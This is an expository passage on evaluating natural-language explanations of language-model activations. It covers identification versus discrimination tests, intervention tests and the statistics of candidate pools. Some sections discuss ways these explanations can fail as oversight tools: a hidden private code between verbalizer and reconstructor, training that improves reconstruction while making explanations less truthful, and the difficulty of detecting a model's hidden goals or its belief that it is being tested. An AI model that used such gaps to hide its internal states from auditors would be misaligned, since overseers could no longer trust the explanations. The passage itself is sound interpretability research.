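Finding the right source doesn't show that the description is true. A judge finds the right source when the description fits it better than it fits the other candidates, and a description with false details can pass that test. Suppose a passage is about a flood on the Danube in Vienna, and the description says "a flood on the Danube in Budapest". The judge picks the candidate that shares the most details with the description, which can still be the Vienna passage if the other candidates share fewer.

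| Pool | Candidate account | Shared details |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of other passages | a flood on the Danube in Vienna (target) | 2 |
| | a chess tournament in Budapest | 1 |
| | a recipe for fish soup | 0 |
| Edited copies of the true account | a flood on the Danube in Vienna (target) | 2 |
| | a flood on the Danube in Budapest | 3 |
| | a drought on the Danube in Vienna | 1 |

The judge picks the true account when the other candidates are accounts of different passages, but picks a false one when they are edited copies of the true account. The first pool tests whether the description can be used to find its source (identification), while the second tests whether it separates what is true of the source from what is false (discrimination).

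A true description can still fail to distinguish the source from the other candidates. "Something about the Danube" is true and is enough to find the passage in the first pool, but in the second the judge can only guess. A low score with edited copies may therefore mean that the description gets the edited details wrong or that it leaves them out.

The distractors in an identification test can be true, because an account of one conversation can also be true of another. Denamganaï concludes that identification scores "should never be reported as measuring truth".

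### Why the distractors decide what a message must say

The difference between the two tests is easier to see in a signalling game, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sees some state of the world and sends a signal. A listener acts on the signal, and both succeed if the action fits the state. For Lewis, a signal's meaning is just the convention the two players settle on. Researchers who study how artificial agents develop languages often use a version in which the listener has to pick out the object the speaker saw.

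Suppose the speaker sees a blue circle and can send only one word. That word must be "blue" if the other candidate is a red circle and "circle" if it is a blue square, but either word will do if it is a red square. If the pool holds both a red circle and a blue square, one word isn't enough. Players who only face red squares have no reason to mention both colour and shape.

An explainer usually doesn't know which distractors the judge will see, so it can't tailor its description to them. The problem is worse for a natural language autoencoder, because its training involves no distractors. Training rewards the verbalizer for text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. If changing "Vienna" to "Budapest" barely changes the rebuilt vector, the verbalizer gets little reward for naming the right city, even though naming the wrong one makes the description false.

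Denamganaï predicted from this that the explanations would identify their source but do poorly at discrimination. The prediction is unproven, so it needs to be tested experimentally.

### True accounts and their edited copies

Denamganaï tested the released autoencoders for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on real conversations between people and a chatbot. After filtering, 96 conversations remained for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. Each autoencoder explained one activation from near the end of each conversation.

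Qwen2.5-7B also wrote the candidates. It read each conversation and wrote four short accounts, one each for the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. In the identification test, the candidates were the true account and accounts of the same aspect from eight other conversations. For the discrimination test, Qwen made false copies of the true account by changing one or two claims, such as turning a question about Python into one about JavaScript.

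To check these labels, Qwen now acted as a judge that could see the conversation, and it rejected 66 of the 400 accounts meant to be true. A false copy had to be fluent, keep much of the original wording and introduce words that didn't occur in the conversation. Qwen also had to prefer the true account to the copy, whichever it saw first. The aim was eight false copies per pool, but of 668 pools, 367 had fewer than eight and 76 were empty.

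The main judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read either the explanation or the conversation and chose one account. To check that the judge used what it read, Denamganaï added the nonsense word "zorblax" to both the true account and the evidence. With the word added, the judge's win rate was 0.98 with the explanation and 0.99 with the conversation, so a low score in the real test is unlikely to be caused by the judge ignoring its evidence.

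The same tests were run with four other kinds of judge. Two used the autoencoder's reconstructor to turn each account into a vector, which one compared with the vector for the explanation and the other with the activation itself. The third was a linear probe that predicted a summary vector of the conversation from the activation. The fourth was a small entailment model that estimated whether the evidence implied each account.

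### Good identification, poor discrimination

The table gives the results for Qwen. The judge's floor is its score with evidence from another conversation. Each figure is the share of the gap between that floor and a perfect score that the judge closed with the right evidence. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account while the false copies stay the same.

| Judge and evidence | Other conversations | Edited copies | Edited copies, true account paraphrased |
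|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, conversation | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Language model, explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor, explanation | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Reconstructor, activation | 60% | 18% | 2% |
| Linear probe, activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |
| Entailment model, conversation | 56% | 63% | not run |
| Entailment model, explanation | 3% | 7% | 3% |

Given the explanation, the language model closed 73 percent of the gap when the distractors came from other conversations, but only 12 percent when they were edited copies. Given the conversation itself, it solved nearly every pool. This is partly because the filters kept a copy only if Qwen could reject it after reading the same conversation. But a much smaller entailment model also closed 63 percent of the gap when given the conversation, so the changed claims weren't obscure.

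Gemma's explanations were more useful, but with them the language model still closed only about a quarter of the gap that the conversation allowed it to close (about 26 percent with edited copies and 25 percent after the paraphrase).

Paraphrasing reduced the gains of the reconstructor and the probe from 17–18 percent to 2–5 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. They seem to have relied more on the wording of the true account than on its claims. The language model kept its small gain, but 96 conversations were too few to tell whether that gain was larger than theirs.

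Other ways of turning an activation into text did no better. Denamganaï tried an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, on Gemma. Using the oracle's answers, the language model closed 19 percent of the gap at the layer the autoencoder reads and 8 percent at the oracle's default layer. The oracle received only a generic request to describe the text, so it might do better if asked about the disputed claim. Using the logit lens, which lists the words an activation would most directly lead the model to produce, the language model closed 2 percent of the gap on Qwen and 7 percent on Gemma.

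### Was the detail in the activation?

An explanation can't be expected to report details that its activation doesn't contain. The accounts cover a whole conversation, while the activation comes from one position in it. The linear probe gives some idea of how much this matters. A perfect prediction of the conversation's summary vector would have closed 81 percent of the gap with edited copies, or 60 percent after the paraphrase, but the probe closed 17 and 5 percent. The details were either missing from the activation or stored in a form that this probe couldn't read, so the verbalizer may not have caused all of the shortfall.

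The test of whether a hint caused a model's answer is more informative here. Denamganaï determined the cause by also running each question without the hint. Readers can't tell from the conversation alone whether the hint made a difference, because either way it shows a hint followed by the hinted letter.

A linear probe trained for this task could partly distinguish the two cases using the activation. Its AUC on two sets of questions was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. A probe could reach such scores partly by detecting whether the hinted answer was right. Qwen's probe still reached 0.84 on questions where every hint was wrong, but there were only 14 such questions and the interval is wide (0.67 to 0.96).

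None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. Once knowing the right answers no longer helped, judges who read the explanations closed at most 8 percent of the gap. These explanations described the activation just before the answer letter, where Qwen's probe did best out of nine positions. When the autoencoder was given Qwen's activation from the end of the hint instead, the explanations did echo the hint's content, but they did so whether or not the hint had any effect. They showed only that the hint was there, which anyone could see.

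### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness comes from how natural language autoencoders are scored. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first identifies the activation as one that responds to apologetic words such as "sorry". The second describes what the activation does, with the claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently.

If the first part alone is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness's description may be good enough to pick out a suspect without confirming what the witness says the suspect did.

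A short proof by Denamganaï shows that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that people will read an explanation correctly. Suppose an autoencoder's verbalizer V writes "Budapest" wherever it used to write "Vienna" and vice versa, and its reconstructor R swaps the words back before reading them. If s is the swap, the new pair turns an activation h into R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))), which equals R(V(h)). Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the text now gets the wrong city.

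The proof shows that a private code is possible, but not that training usually produces one. The warm start and the style penalty both push the verbalizer towards ordinary English. Denamganaï looked for private codes by using each autoencoder's reconstructor to score the other's explanations. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own did. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor had a 12-point advantage on edited copies, but the advantage disappeared when the true account was a paraphrase. A private code therefore doesn't explain why both autoencoders did poorly.

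Experimental evidence also suggests that an explanation can support good reconstruction without being true. In an experiment that Denamganaï describes, researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary explanations and the other from deliberately implausible ones.

| Starting explanations | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
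|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but a language model judged about ten times as many of the first one's claims to be plausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder's explanations less plausible while improving reconstruction. Denamganaï notes that nobody validated the plausibility judge, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Since the reconstructor could use the implausible explanations, they must still have carried information about the activations, perhaps through a correct theme or a quoted word.

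The developers have some evidence that a claim's truth affects reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and found that removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if reconstruction depended on closeness to the text, since true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the text, so the test doesn't cover claims about what the model was doing. The pattern was too noisy for people to use the reconstructor to check individual claims reliably.

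### What identification is still worth

A text that identifies its source carries information about that source. The language model's win rate against accounts of other conversations was 0.86 with the right explanation and 0.47 with the wrong one. Fluent text unrelated to the activation couldn't produce that difference.

However, the information may only summarise the conversation. Denamganaï cites Anurin (2026), who found that released autoencoders largely summarise their input. Earlier, Chalnev (2026) found that explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but took this mostly as evidence "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

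Defenders of the method can fairly object that the edited copies test the wrong kind of fact. A reader can tell from the conversation, without an autoencoder, whether the user asked about Python. Denamganaï proves that for such facts the explanation can't contain more information than the conversation does. The method is meant for facts that the conversation doesn't reveal, such as what the model is planning. Denamganaï answers that facts about the conversation are the easy case, so failing on them gives no reason to expect success on harder ones. This answer isn't decisive, because an activation might encode a plan strongly and a detail of the conversation weakly. The hint test provides direct evidence on the harder kind of fact, but it covers only one such fact.

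The test also differs from the way the developers use the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for themes instead of individual claims and confirming important findings by other methods. They also advise giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which they found were more likely to be true. Denamganaï's judges saw one explanation of one activation. A fairer test of the recommended practice would give the judge explanations from several neighbouring tokens and keep the same edited copies.

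Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to confirm findings by other methods helps least in the cases where people most need confirmation. Researchers can check why a model switched language by inspecting its training data. But if they want to know whether a deployed model has a hidden goal or believes it is being tested, they have no record of the truth to compare the explanation with.

### Newer tests on auditing tasks

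In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests around facts that matter when auditing a model. In one set, the task is to identify the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the documents, with almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. This is good evidence that an explanation can reveal something the model represents but doesn't report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so some readers can infer these facts from the text.

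Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. They compared 438 cases in which the hint caused the wrong answer with 438 in which the model would have given the same wrong answer without it. Scores rose early in training, but neither further training nor changes to the autoencoder improved them. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under another prompt. Denamganaï did find such information using probes, but with different models and hints, so it is still unclear why the scores stopped improving.

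For other tasks, more training made the explanations worse. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs of 500 steps each. Every score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for dating books and for showing how the model had solved a mathematics problem. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction could therefore get less informative explanations.

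Directly rewarding truth made the explanations' claims about the text substantially more accurate. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model read the text and scored each explanation, crediting true claims and penalizing false ones. The only clear drawback was that the explanations less often mentioned concepts that had been added to the activations of the model being explained.

When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations contained fewer of them, mainly because they became vague. That change would improve a score based on counting false claims, but not one based on picking the source from a pool of edited copies, because a vague explanation doesn't help the judge choose between them.

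### What intervention tests add

An intervention test changes the model's internal state and checks whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld's standard is an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the feature hadn't represented the state, the answer should not have changed in that way. A retrieval test can't provide this kind of evidence, because it doesn't measure what the model does with the feature.

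Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests by editing explanations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the explanation of its activation mentioned "rabbit". They changed the explanation's rabbit theme to a mouse theme, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, sometimes with odd phrases such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so adding the difference may simply have made that word more likely.

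A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised. They changed only "reward" to "penalty", so the edit didn't directly promote odd numbers. Adding the resulting vector made odd answers more common, and it worked better than a random vector. The setting is artificial, and the original behaviour didn't appear when the researchers tried the public version of the model.

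Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but question whether the state is a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, could respond to the same edit in the same way. They propose using the method to check each claim about what an activation does. The researcher edits the claim and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If the vector does change, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true.

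The result still depends on which alternatives the researcher considers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when they made prompts more realistic, explanations mentioned being tested less often. That fits a model that believes it is being tested, but also one that only registers that a prompt looks artificial. To tell these apart, a researcher needs an intervention that would make the two models behave differently, just as a retrieval test needs a distractor that only the true description rules out.

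## Can scores from different pools be put on one scale?

Scores from different pools can only partly be put on one scale. If the distractors in every pool are drawn at random from the same collection, several formulas can correct for the number of distractors, though they give different results. No general formula can correct for differences in how the distractors were chosen.

Suppose one explainer scores 90 percent when the judge chooses between two candidates, and another scores 61 percent when the judge chooses among ten, with random distractors in both cases. Depending on the formula used to put these scores on one scale, the first explainer ranks higher, the second ranks higher, or the two are equal.

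### Subtracting the chance level

The simplest correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. With m candidates, an accuracy of a becomes (a − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m). The two-way score becomes 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 and the ten-way score becomes 0.51/0.90 ≈ 0.57, so the first explainer is still ahead.

This correction is exact for a judge that either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the candidates. If the judge knows the answer in a share g of trials, its accuracy is g + (1 − g)/m, and the formula recovers g. Real judges are often partly informed. For example, a judge that reads "something to do with water" can rule out court rulings but not lakes. Each random distractor added to the pool might be another lake, so accuracy falls further than the formula predicts.

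*A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) extends the correction to any measure based on ranks. It subtracts the measure's expected value under random ranking and divides by the distance from that value to the measure's maximum. Both quantities depend only on the pool sizes, so readers can apply the correction to published scores. For the same reason, the correction can't change the order of two methods tested on the same pools.

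Correcting the scores can change comparisons between datasets. Hoyt and colleagues tested four models on four knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as "Vienna lies on the Danube". The models filled in missing links by ranking the possible entities. Before the correction, one model, TuckER, had a higher mean reciprocal rank on Nations, a graph with 14 entities, than on the much larger WN18-RR. After it, TuckER scored higher on WN18-RR.

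Some researchers divide the score by chance instead of subtracting chance from it, which favours large pools. The two-way score is 1.8 times chance and the ten-way score is 6.1 times chance, but even a perfect two-way score would be only twice chance. Khajehnejad and colleagues report such multiples for their brain scans. For the BOLD5000 collection, the multiple rose from about 5 when the candidates were its own 113 images to about 85 when they were all 12,819 images, even though accuracy fell sharply.

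Hoyt and colleagues also propose a z-score, the distance from chance in standard deviations. With 100 trials, the z-score is 8 for the two-way score and 17 for the ten-way score. With 400 trials, both z-scores would double, although the explanations would be no better. A z-score shows how strong the evidence is that the judge isn't guessing, so it is a poor measure of how good an explanation is.

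### Scales based on rank

The pairwise win rate needs no correction for pool size because its chance level is always one half. Knowledge graph researchers derived an equivalent scale from the average rank. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* that an average rank of 10 may be excellent among a million candidates but is about what guessing gives among 20.

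The adjusted mean rank index is 1 − (MR − 1)/(E − 1), where MR is the average rank and E is its expected value under random ordering, which is (m + 1)/2 for pools of m candidates. The index is 1 if every target ranks first, averages 0 for random guessing, and is −1 if every target ranks last. The final line of the original derivation leaves out the "1 −", but *An Open Challenge for Inductive Link Prediction on Knowledge Graphs* (2022) gives the formula correctly. When all pools have the same size, the index equals twice the win rate minus 1.

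Berrendorf and colleagues tested the index on entity alignment, in which a model matches entries in two knowledge graphs, here a Chinese and an English one. Candidates usually come only from the test set, so when researchers train on more of the data, there are fewer candidates and scores improve even if the model has learned nothing. Evaluating the same trained model on larger test sets raised its average rank almost in proportion to their size but barely changed the index. Measured by the index, extra training data did help, but with diminishing returns.

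The index and the average win rate can differ when pools vary in size. Suppose a target ranks last of two candidates in one trial and first of 100 in another. The average win rate is 0.5, the same as guessing. The average rank is 1.5, while guessing would give an expected average of 26, so the index is 0.98. The large pool has more influence on the index because it contributes most of the expected rank. Pool sizes often become unequal when researchers remove duplicates of the target. Researchers should then average the win rates if they want each trial to count equally.

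Both scales weight every place in the ranking equally, so a vague explainer can score very well. In the earlier example with 10,000 candidates, method A always ranked the target 100th and gets an index of 0.98, while method B ranked it first half the time and gets 0.50.

Win rates also compare candidates only within a pool. Denamganaï explains that this amounts to letting the judge use a different cut-off for each conversation. A monitor that must flag false accounts with one fixed cut-off may do worse than you would expect from its win rate.

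### Ties

Berrendorf and colleagues found that published code handles ties in several ways. An optimistic rank puts the target ahead of every candidate with the same score, and a pessimistic rank puts it behind them. Other programs use whatever order the sorting algorithm returns. A judge that gives all 100 candidates the same score would get a perfect result under the optimistic rule. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend averaging the optimistic and pessimistic ranks, which gives this judge an index of 0.

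Giving tied candidates their average rank works for the win rate and the index but not for measures that emphasise the top places. Suppose the target shares the highest score with four distractors, which could easily happen if a judge rates 100 candidates from 1 to 10. Its average rank is 3, so it scores 0 on top-1 accuracy and 0.33 on reciprocal rank. If researchers instead break the tie at random many times and average the results, it scores 0.20 and 0.46. With random tie-breaking, a judge that can't tell the candidates apart scores at chance level on both measures.

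### The sensitivity index d′

Psychologists who study perception have long used signal detection theory to compare tests with different numbers of choices. The theory assumes that a judge forms a noisy impression of how well each candidate fits, then picks the candidate with the strongest impression. Impressions of distractors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and impressions of the target follow the same distribution shifted up by d′.

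If the target's impression has strength x, a given distractor is weaker with probability Φ(x), the area under the normal curve to the left of x. All m − 1 distractors are weaker with probability Φ(x)^(m − 1). Averaging over the possible values of x gives the accuracy, where φ is the height of the normal curve:

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx

*A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) lists d′ values, computed numerically, for up to 1,000 candidates. An explainer that scores 90 percent with two candidates has a d′ of 1.81, and one that scores 61 percent with ten has a d′ of 1.80. The two are about equally good on this scale, whereas chance correction gives them 0.80 and 0.57.

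The two methods give different results because they rest on different assumptions about how difficulty varies between trials. The table shows how a two-way score of 90 percent would change in larger random pools under three assumptions.

| Assumption | 2 candidates | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target wins 90% of its pairs | 90% | 39% | 4% | 0% |
| Normal impressions, d′ = 1.81 | 90% | 61% | 42% | 9% |
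| The judge knows 80% of answers and guesses the rest | 90% | 82% | 81% | 80% |

Researchers can find out which row is right by testing the same explanations at two or more pool sizes, because a single two-way score isn't enough to tell. If d′ stays the same across pool sizes, the normal model is a reasonable way to convert scores between them.

The model also requires the distractors to be equally hard. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (Bradley and Massof, 2019) gives a general formula in which each distractor has its own distribution, and the usual d′ is the special case in which they are all identical. Suppose a pool of ten contains the target, one distractor that beats it half the time, and eight that never do. Accuracy is 50 percent, so d′ is 1.47. Removing the eight easy distractors leaves accuracy at 50 percent, but d′ drops to 0.

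The distractors must also be independent. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* states this assumption for a function that does the conversion. If nine distractors are near-copies of one another and always get the same score, the ten-way test is really a two-way test. Treating it as ten-way would convert an accuracy of 90 percent to a d′ of 2.98 instead of 1.81. Edited copies of one true account are likely to cause this problem because they share most of their wording.

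Finally, the target's impressions must vary as much as the distractors' do. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* gives an example with unequal spreads, in which accuracy is 74, 64 and 58 percent with two, three and four choices. Hacker and Ratcliff's table would convert these scores to d′ values of 0.91, 1.02 and 1.09, so the judge would seem to improve as the pool grew.

### Estimating how hard each pool is

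Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. Bradley and Massof show that the Rasch model suits multiple-choice tasks only if the number of choices is small and the same for every question. They therefore set d′ equal to ability minus difficulty, so that the formula accounts for each question's chance level.

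In a test of this method, 50 people with impaired vision looked at 64 sets of three photographs of a face. For each set, they named the person's gender, picked the photograph with a different expression and named that expression. The first task has two choices and the others have three, but the method places all 192 questions on one scale. It first estimates each question's difficulty by treating all the answers as coming from one average person, then estimates each person's ability. A slower method that repeats both steps gave nearly the same results, with average differences of 0.03 in ability and 0.11 in difficulty.

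For explanations, explainers would take the place of the people, and each target with its pool would be a question. An explainer tested on hard pools could then be compared fairly with one tested on easy pools, as long as enough other explainers had been tested on both. Without shared pools or shared explainers, a low score could equally be due to a poor explainer or a hard pool. No calibration of this kind appears to have been published for explanation tests.

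Item response theory is hard to apply here because papers on explanations usually compare only a handful of methods, while studies using the theory often have hundreds or thousands of participants. A more basic problem is that the item response model gives each explainer a single ability, so the better explainer should have the better chance on every pool. Methods A and B violate this assumption because A is better in small pools and B in large ones. Researchers could fit a separate ability for each kind of pool, but they would then lose the single scale.

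### Information in bits

A score can also measure how much the explanation reduces the judge's uncertainty about which candidate is the target. Before reading the explanation, a judge facing m equally likely candidates needs log₂ m bits to identify the target, which is 1 bit for two candidates and 3.32 for ten. If the judge gives the target probability p after reading, it still needs −log₂ p bits, and the score is the average reduction.

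Many models maximise this quantity in contrastive learning, where a model learns to pick out the true match for an input from a batch of wrong ones. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) used it as a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The original derivation relied on an approximation, but *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proved the bound without it.

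Many judges name one candidate and give no probabilities. Researchers can assign the named candidate a probability equal to the judge's accuracy a and divide the rest evenly among the other m − 1 candidates. The score is then log₂ m + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(m − 1)). This gives 0.53 bits for the two-way test and 1.12 bits for the ten-way test, so the second explainer now looks better.

However good the explanation is, the score can't exceed log₂ m, where m is the number of candidates. Identifying one feature among 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, but the score on a ten-way test can't exceed 3.32 bits. Poole and colleagues note that the score is therefore a loose lower bound on mutual information whenever the true value is above log₂ m. They describe related bounds that can reach higher values, but these give less stable estimates. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information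 Estimation* (2025) argues that the original score is not a valid estimator of mutual information and proposes a corrected version.

More trials don't fully solve the problem either. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that guarantees a minimum value for mutual information with 99 percent confidence, whatever the distribution of the data. With N samples (at least 50), this minimum will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 in natural-log units, or about 27 bits for 1,000 samples. The limit arises because samples can miss rare events. Even if a judge rejects 1,000 random distractors, one in every thousand remaining items might fit the explanation just as well. The limit hardly matters for a dictionary of 10,000 features, but it could matter for whole activations, which may hold far more information.

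The link to mutual information also requires random distractors. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 features are about water. A description that says only "something to do with water" narrows the choice from 10,000 features to 50, and so provides 7.6 bits. In a pool of only water features it scores 0, because the score then measures only information beyond the subject, which is at most 5.6 bits.

### Rescaling by a measured floor

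All the corrections so far use a theoretical chance level, which is too low if clues in the pool help the judge pick the right item without its explanation. Denamganaï instead uses the shuffled-explanation floor, the judge's win rate when given another item's explanation. The gain is (AUC − floor)/(1 − floor), where AUC is the win rate with the right explanation. With a floor of 0.56 and an AUC of 0.615, the gain is 0.055/0.44, or about 12 percent. With a chance level of 0.50 instead, it would be 23 percent, nearly half of which comes from clues in the pool.

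The formula has the same structure as chance correction and a similar weakness. It assumes that the explanation can help only with the part of the task that the clues leave unsolved. If the floor is below chance, the formula overstates the gain. With a floor of 0.32, the lowest that Denamganaï measured, a judge that was given the right explanation but only guessed would have a gain of 26 percent.

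High floors make the gain unstable. If a judge scores 0.97, the gain is 40 percent with a floor of 0.95 but 25 percent with a floor of 0.96. The floor is also estimated from a limited number of trials, so the margin of error for the gain has to include the uncertainty in both scores. Denamganaï handles this by resampling whole conversations, so both scores change together.

### Counting in random distractors

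Beňová and colleagues express a pool's hardness as the number of random distractors that would lower the score to the same level, which readers can understand without a formula. In the photo collection that SugarCrepe is based on, for example, ten wrong images retrieved by other models lowered the score as much as 130 to 230 random ones when the models being tested searched with a caption.

The range comes from differences between models, so the unit depends on the model as well as the distractors. It also depends on the explanation. In the earlier pool with four distractors about water and five others, a judge reading "mentions of rivers" scores 84 percent, the same as with about 825 random distractors. For "something to do with water", the same pool is as hard as about 1,130 random distractors. Anyone who publishes an equivalent should therefore name the judge and the explanations used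 to produce it.

### One set of ranks on every scale

Suppose a judge ranks 10,000 features against each of five descriptions, and the features described (the targets) rank 1st, 3rd, 10th, 50th and 200th. Each target shares its subject with 499 other features, which include every feature ranked above it. The first four columns of scores below use random distractors, and the last uses nine distractors drawn at random from the 499. The descriptions and the judge's rankings are the same in every column.

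| Measure | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10 candidates, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 99.5% | 95.6% | 72.9% | 44.1% | 64.3% |
| Multiple of chance | 2.0 | 9.6 | 73 | 441 | 6.4 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| z-score, 100 trials | 9.9 | 28.5 | 72 | 139 | 18.1 |
| Adjusted mean reciprocal rank | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
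| Pairwise win rate | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.896 |
| Adjusted mean rank index | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Gain over an assumed floor of 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| d′ | 3.63 | 3.50 | 3.16 | 3.08 | 1.90 |
| Information, from the judge's picks | 0.95 bits | 2.92 bits | 4.00 bits | 3.40 bits | 1.25 bits |
| Equivalent random distractors | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 | about 190 |

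Only the win rate and the two measures calculated from it stay the same in all four random pools, but they are so close to their maximum that they would barely rise if these descriptions improved. Chance-corrected accuracy falls by more than half between two and 1,000 candidates. d′ falls by only 15 percent, so the normal model fits these ranks fairly well but not exactly. The information score drops between 100 and 1,000 candidates because it counts only the judge's first choice, not how close the target came to winning.

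The same-subject pool in the last column differs from the pool in the second only in where the distractors come from, but every score is lower. Compared with the pool of 1,000 random candidates, the same-subject pool has higher chance-corrected accuracy (0.60 against 0.44) but lower d′ (1.90 against 3.08), so the two measures order the pools differently. The equivalent number of random distractors places both kinds of pool on one scale, but we can calculate it only because we know the judge's full ranking.

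### Wrong labels and different questions

A correction for pool size counts every lost point as a failure to find the target, even if the label is wrong. If 2 percent of distractors are also correct, a perfect explanation scores 43 percent in a pool of 100, and chance correction changes this only to 0.42. The general formula of Hoyt and colleagues suggests replacing the theoretical maximum with the highest score a perfect explanation could reach, so that a perfect explanation would score 1. But researchers would need to know how many distractors are correct, and once they have identified those distractors, they can remove them from the pool instead.

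When ranking the answer being tested, link prediction tests routinely leave out the question's other known answers. This removes only recorded answers, and most knowledge graphs are incomplete.

Pools can also test different things. Denamganaï's gains of 73 percent for identification and 12 percent for discrimination come from the same formula, judge and explanations, but their average would depend mainly on how many pools of each kind the benchmark included.

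## What should a benchmark report so that its scores can be compared?

Researchers should publish the candidate pools themselves, along with evidence of how hard the pools are and what a judge could score without the explanations. Readers can't calculate this information afterwards. Researchers in search, link prediction and recommendation have tried many ways of fixing or documenting their pools, and some of these caused new problems.

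### What older benchmarks changed

TREC's organisers kept records of how they built their pools. For TREC-8, they recorded which of the 129 submitted runs they had used, how far down each list documents were judged, and all 86,830 judgments. More than 20 years later, these records let Voorhees and colleagues find the documents that nobody had judged and test whether the collection was still fair to new systems.

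In link prediction on graphs, many benchmarks gave every method the same random wrong answers as candidates, which removed differences due to a lucky draw. However, Li, Shomer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, found that shared candidates did not make published scores comparable. One model rose from a published score of 57.5 percent to 66.1 percent, and from seventh place to first, when they let it use the same extra links at test time as its competitors. They also found the random wrong answers too easy, because almost none of the pairs had a neighbour in common, so they chose hard wrong answers for each true link instead.

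Easy candidates can make scores misleading. In the dataset ogbl-wikikg2, which has 2.5 million entities, each test question comes with 500 random wrong answers. *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021) describes a model that reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.23 even though it ignores the subject of the question and prefers the most common answers to that type of question. To answer which language a person speaks, the model only had to find the language in the pool, because only about one pool in 20 would contain a second one. *AutoWeird* (2022) partly attributes the success of an odd scoring function, found by random search, to the same weakness. It suggests using all the entities as candidates, or closely related ones, or more than 500.

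Publishing the candidates can also reveal answers. For a 2021 competition, Open Graph Benchmark supplied 1,000 random wrong answers with each correct one. *NOTE* (2021), a report on one entry, describes dropping entities that rarely appeared among the candidates, and recommends that organisers stop supplying candidates. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Report of Team GraphMIRAcles in the WikiKG90M-LSC Track of OGB-LSC*, also used the test candidates and reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.971. Their model scored 0.953 without them, but on the validation data, so the gap only roughly indicates the benefit.

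In Open Graph Benchmark's *OGB-LSC dataset updates* (2021), the organisers then announced a version without candidate lists. Models now have to find the answer among all the entities, so they can't use this shortcut.

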